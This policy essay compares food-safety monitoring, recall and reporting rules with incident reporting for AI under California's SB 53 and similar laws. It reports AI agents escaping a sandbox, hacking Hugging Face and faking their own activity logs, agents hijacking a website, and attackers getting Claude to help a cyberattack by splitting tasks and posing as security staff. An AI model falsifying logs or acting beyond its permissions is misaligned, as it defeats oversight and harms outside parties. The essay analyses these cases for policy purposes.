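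The duty in Article 25 applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. If a producer of cultivated duck learned from a new paper that one of its growth factors survives cooking, it would have to report this even if no customer had complained.

In the United States, USDA inspectors normally visit meat-processing plants at least once per shift. Their responsibility for cultivated chicken begins when the cells are harvested. A plant that learns it has shipped unsafe or mislabelled meat must tell the USDA within 24 hours.

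Batch records make a recall possible. A cultivated meat producer can record which vial of cells, which deliveries of medium and which tank it used for each batch. If a supplier later finds that a delivery was contaminated, the producer can work out which batches to recall. EU law also requires every food business to know who supplied it and which businesses it sold to, so investigators can trace a product from one business to the next. In the L-tryptophan outbreak, investigators used lot numbers to trace the source to a single manufacturer.

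Firms carry out most recalls themselves. The FDA has been able to order them since 2011. The USDA can only request them, but it can detain meat and withdraw its inspectors from a plant, which stops the plant from selling anything.

Labels help buyers and doctors connect an illness with a food. Australia and New Zealand require the words "cell-cultured" or "cell-cultivated", but restaurant diners often don't read the label. The food may also contain several ingredients that could have caused the illness. In FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat's trust and safety challenge* (2026), Jaydee Hanson of the Center for Food Safety says most products sold as cultivated meat in the US are really engineered soy-based alternatives. Someone who reacts to such a product may be reacting to the soy.

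### The plant sterol spreads

The best-documented case of monitoring is margarine with added plant sterols, which resemble cholesterol and reduce how much of it the gut absorbs. The UK's Food Standards Agency put the useful dose at 2 to 3 grams a day and noted some evidence that large amounts over a long time might also affect the absorption of fat-soluble nutrients. The EU authorised spreads with added sterols in 2000. The first applicant had proposed them as a way for people with high cholesterol to lower it (Scientific Committee on Food, 2003).

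In a 2002 opinion, the Scientific Committee on Food, which advised the Commission before EFSA existed, estimated that Europeans ate an average of about 25 grams of butter or margarine a day. The spreads could contain up to 8% sterols, so an average user would get about 2 grams of sterols a day.

The committee was concerned about beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. It asked the applicant to collect data on consumption and health after the launch, including beta-carotene levels in the blood. The effects of persistently low levels were largely unknown, according to a 2003 opinion on the website of Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR (2003).

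Unilever monitored its phytosterol-enriched spreads through telephone care lines and market surveys, according to *Phytosterol-enriched products on the Irish market*. It wanted to know whether people used the product as predicted, whether the known effects matched the forecast, and whether anything unexpected happened. The target group was buying the spreads, but people ate less than the safety assessment had assumed. Blood levels of some carotenoids fell in long-term users. In another study, reported in NutraIngredients' *Phytosterols/stanols work in real populations, says study* (2006), cholesterol fell in people who had bought such spreads for themselves, although they ate less than the recommended amount.

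Low intake was reassuring for safety, but the forecast covered only spreads. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 31 March 2004* (2004) also allowed sterols in milk and yoghurt products and spicy sauces. By then the EU's scientists advised people not to exceed 3 grams of sterols a day. Researchers in Belgium later found that people outside the target group were eating the enriched foods too. They calculated that if every Belgian adult used the margarine, 17% of women and 29% of men would exceed 3 grams. If everyone also had a daily enriched yoghurt drink, the figures would be 40% and 53%. This was a worst case, since most adults bought neither.

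The European Commission relied on a labelling rule, also from 2004, to help buyers avoid excessive intake. Labels must say that the food is for people who want to lower their cholesterol, and advise against eating more than 3 grams a day. IFST's *Phytosterol esters (Plant Sterol and Stanol Esters)*, from a British professional body for food scientists, points out that approving more foods made this advice harder to follow. EFSA later considered new publications on sterol levels in the blood and saw no need to change the advice.

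Monitoring continued for at least fifteen years. *Consumer purchase behaviour of foods with added phytosterols in six European countries* describes a 2015 survey that used purchase data from 80,825 households. These data are good for estimating how much people buy, but they don't show who in the household ate the spread and are little use for detecting disease. Customers are also unlikely to report a heart attack to the manufacturer.

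### Slow harm and common diseases

Three patients were enough to alert doctors to the L-tryptophan illness because its symptoms were so unusual. A food that made a common disease slightly more common would give no such signal.

About 45 in 100,000 Americans develop bowel cancer each year. Suppose 10,000 people ate cultivated chicken regularly and it raised their risk by 18%, the figure the WHO's cancer agency gave for 50 grams of processed meat a day. They would have about 5.3 cases a year instead of 4.5. Chance alone typically moves a count of 4.5 up or down by about two, so nobody would notice the increase. Even if researchers knew exactly who ate the chicken and how many cases to expect without it, the excess would take about 27 years to reach twice the chance variation.

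Nobody appears to run a programme like Unilever's for cultivated meat. Regulators rely on inspections, complaints and doctors' reports, as they do for other food. These would probably catch a bad batch that made many diners at one restaurant ill the same evening.

Much less is known about rarer reactions to cultivated meat, because so few people have eaten it. No official count exists, but if 100,000 people have eaten it and health authorities heard about every illness, an absence of reports would put the rate below about 3 in 100,000. However, the CDC has estimated that about 29 cases of *Salmonella* go undiagnosed for each one that a laboratory confirms. If illness from cultivated meat were equally likely to go unnoticed, the true rate could be as high as 90 in 100,000.

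### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.
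- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four triggers with a shorter deadline. The deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by investigating slowly. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

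The EU's code of practice sets separate reporting deadlines for different harms. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covers the two shortest, for critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also covers the timetable. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

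| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US meat and poultry | Unsafe or mislabelled product has left the plant | 24 hours |
| EU novel food | New information that might affect the safety assessment | Immediately |
| California | One of the four incidents | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | One of the four incidents | 72 hours |
| All three states | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
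| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The state reporting deadlines are reasonable, but too few events trigger them. A meat plant must report contaminated chicken even if no one has eaten it yet, whereas a developer whose most dangerous model has been stolen need not tell California unless somebody is hurt. By then, the thief may have had the model for months.

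act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. It also expects developers to track relevant information before anything happens, because evidence of what led up to an incident is easily lost or overwritten. Food firms keep batch records for the same reason.

### The first year in California

The law's most important test came when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it.

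The official's reading is questionable. Nobody was injured, but an outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like the fourth trigger. They were taking a test of hacking skill, not one designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that the behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law needs a clearer trigger because it leaves room for this argument even after such an event.

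Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. Reuters later connected OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which AI agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

In a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical before SB 53 are now documented. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. They defend the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but say California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. By that standard the law's first year was disappointing, because the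 year's best evidence reached the state by other means.

The public will learn little from the incident reports. California keeps them confidential and must produce an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Food agencies publish recall notices with the brand and lot number so that buyers can check their refrigerators. A company that has given a model access to its systems also needs to know which model was involved and what to look for, so some incident reports ought to lead to a similar notice.

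OpenAI now wants a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* proposed wider incident reporting, verified plans for shutting models down, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These changes still need legislation.

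Article 25 of the EU's novel food law would be a good template for the new trigger. A developer would report anything it learned that might change its safety case for a model. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and a theft of weights that injured no one, and officials would not have to argue about whether an event was catastrophic enough to report. It would produce more reports than the four triggers, but only a few companies would have to file them.

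Someone also needs to check that firms comply with a duty to report. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual outside audit that covers how they identify and respond to incidents. An annual audit is better than none, but the embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are more likely to notice an incident when it happens.

### What developers can see

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can record every request and response. It could check every day, without a survey, whether people use the product as predicted, which was Unilever's first question. Automatic filters can flag suspicious requests for staff to examine, and the company can close an account within minutes.

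In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had split the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and told the model that they worked for a security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. By then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets, so the monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

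Some customers pay for arrangements under which the developer keeps no records, and an attacker can spread requests over many accounts or several companies' models. The developer also rarely sees what people do with a model's answers. If a model helps someone with one step of making a poison, the person may use the answer months later, out of the developer's sight. Food surveillance has the reverse problem, because doctors see the illness and have to work out what the patient ate. A public health agency that noticed an unusual poisoning could therefore learn a lot from a developer's records, if the law let it request them quickly.

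Slow harms are hard to establish even with perfect records. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't show whether the chatbot made anyone's condition worse, because many people would have had such thoughts anyway and some may have found the conversations helpful. As with bowel cancer, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, who are getting harder to find.

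### Switching off a hosted model

Withdrawing a hosted model is much easier than recalling food because customers hold no copies of it. The developer can withdraw it worldwide at once by ceasing to run it, as the shutdown of Claude Fable showed.

Withdrawing an AI model can disrupt customers more than withdrawing a novel food. Someone who can't buy cultivated chicken can eat ordinary chicken, but a hospital whose software depends on a withdrawn model may have to switch to one that responds differently to the same instructions, then retest its software. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, enough users objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. A company that expects such objections may hesitate to withdraw a model over evidence that is worrying but incomplete.

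Developers could reduce the disruption from withdrawing a model by keeping the previous model ready to take over, provided it doesn't have the same fault. Hospitals, banks and power companies could test their systems with the previous model in advance. Regulators could also order a partial withdrawal, such as removing one tool or limiting access to customers whose identity the developer has checked.

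### Open-weight models

Monitoring and withdrawal don't work once a developer has published a model's weights. People run copies on their own computers, so the developer cannot see requests or accounts and cannot switch the model off. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer could take down the official download page but could not delete the copies.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to deal with part of the danger before release by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the filtering cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by early December the model ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's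 index, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research.

Filtering training data is still one of the better safeguards for an open-weight model, because people can quickly train a model to stop refusing, but teaching it something it never learned takes more work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained without material on biological threats resisted long attempts to put the knowledge back, though they could still use such information if someone supplied it with the question. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because much of the skill is understanding ordinary software, which customers want, and Moonshot's result is consistent with this.

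Before an open-weight model is published, reviewers need to test what it can do after a determined person has removed its safeguards and trained it further on harmful material. How well it refuses harmful requests at release matters very little.

Kimi's developer launched the model twelve days before publishing its weights, and a similar arrangement could be workable for reviews. A developer could first offer a model as a hosted service, then publish the weights only when the review was complete. Until then, it could still withdraw the model, and testers could attack it while customers revealed unexpected faults. Twelve days would be too short for a model with such strong hacking skills, but sixty might be enough.

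Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps it even if the developer discontinues the model or another government orders it withdrawn, and outside researchers can examine the model freely. These are good reasons to allow most open-weight releases, but much weaker reasons to allow the release of a model that could help an ordinary person kill thousands.

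### Whether monitoring would come in time

Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act after the first signs of harm and before the worst of it. The harm from fraud, bad medical advice or unhealthy attachment to a chatbot builds up over many users, so a developer that looks for it can change the model before most of it has happened. The plant sterol programme is a fairly good template for monitoring these harms.

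A cyberattack takes much less time. The agents breached Hugging Face within hours, according to KQED, so a report within 15 days or even 24 hours would not have prevented it. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack. That left time to stop the agents, if OpenAI had treated the early signs as an incident or been required to tell someone who would. A regulator therefore gains more from learning of the first signs of an attack than from a prompt report of the damage.

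A biological attack might also leave some time to intervene, because a person who has the instructions still needs to obtain materials and make them work. A developer that hosts the model could notice the attacker's questions and call the police. If the attacker used an open-weight model, no one else would see the questions, and the first report would probably come from a hospital.
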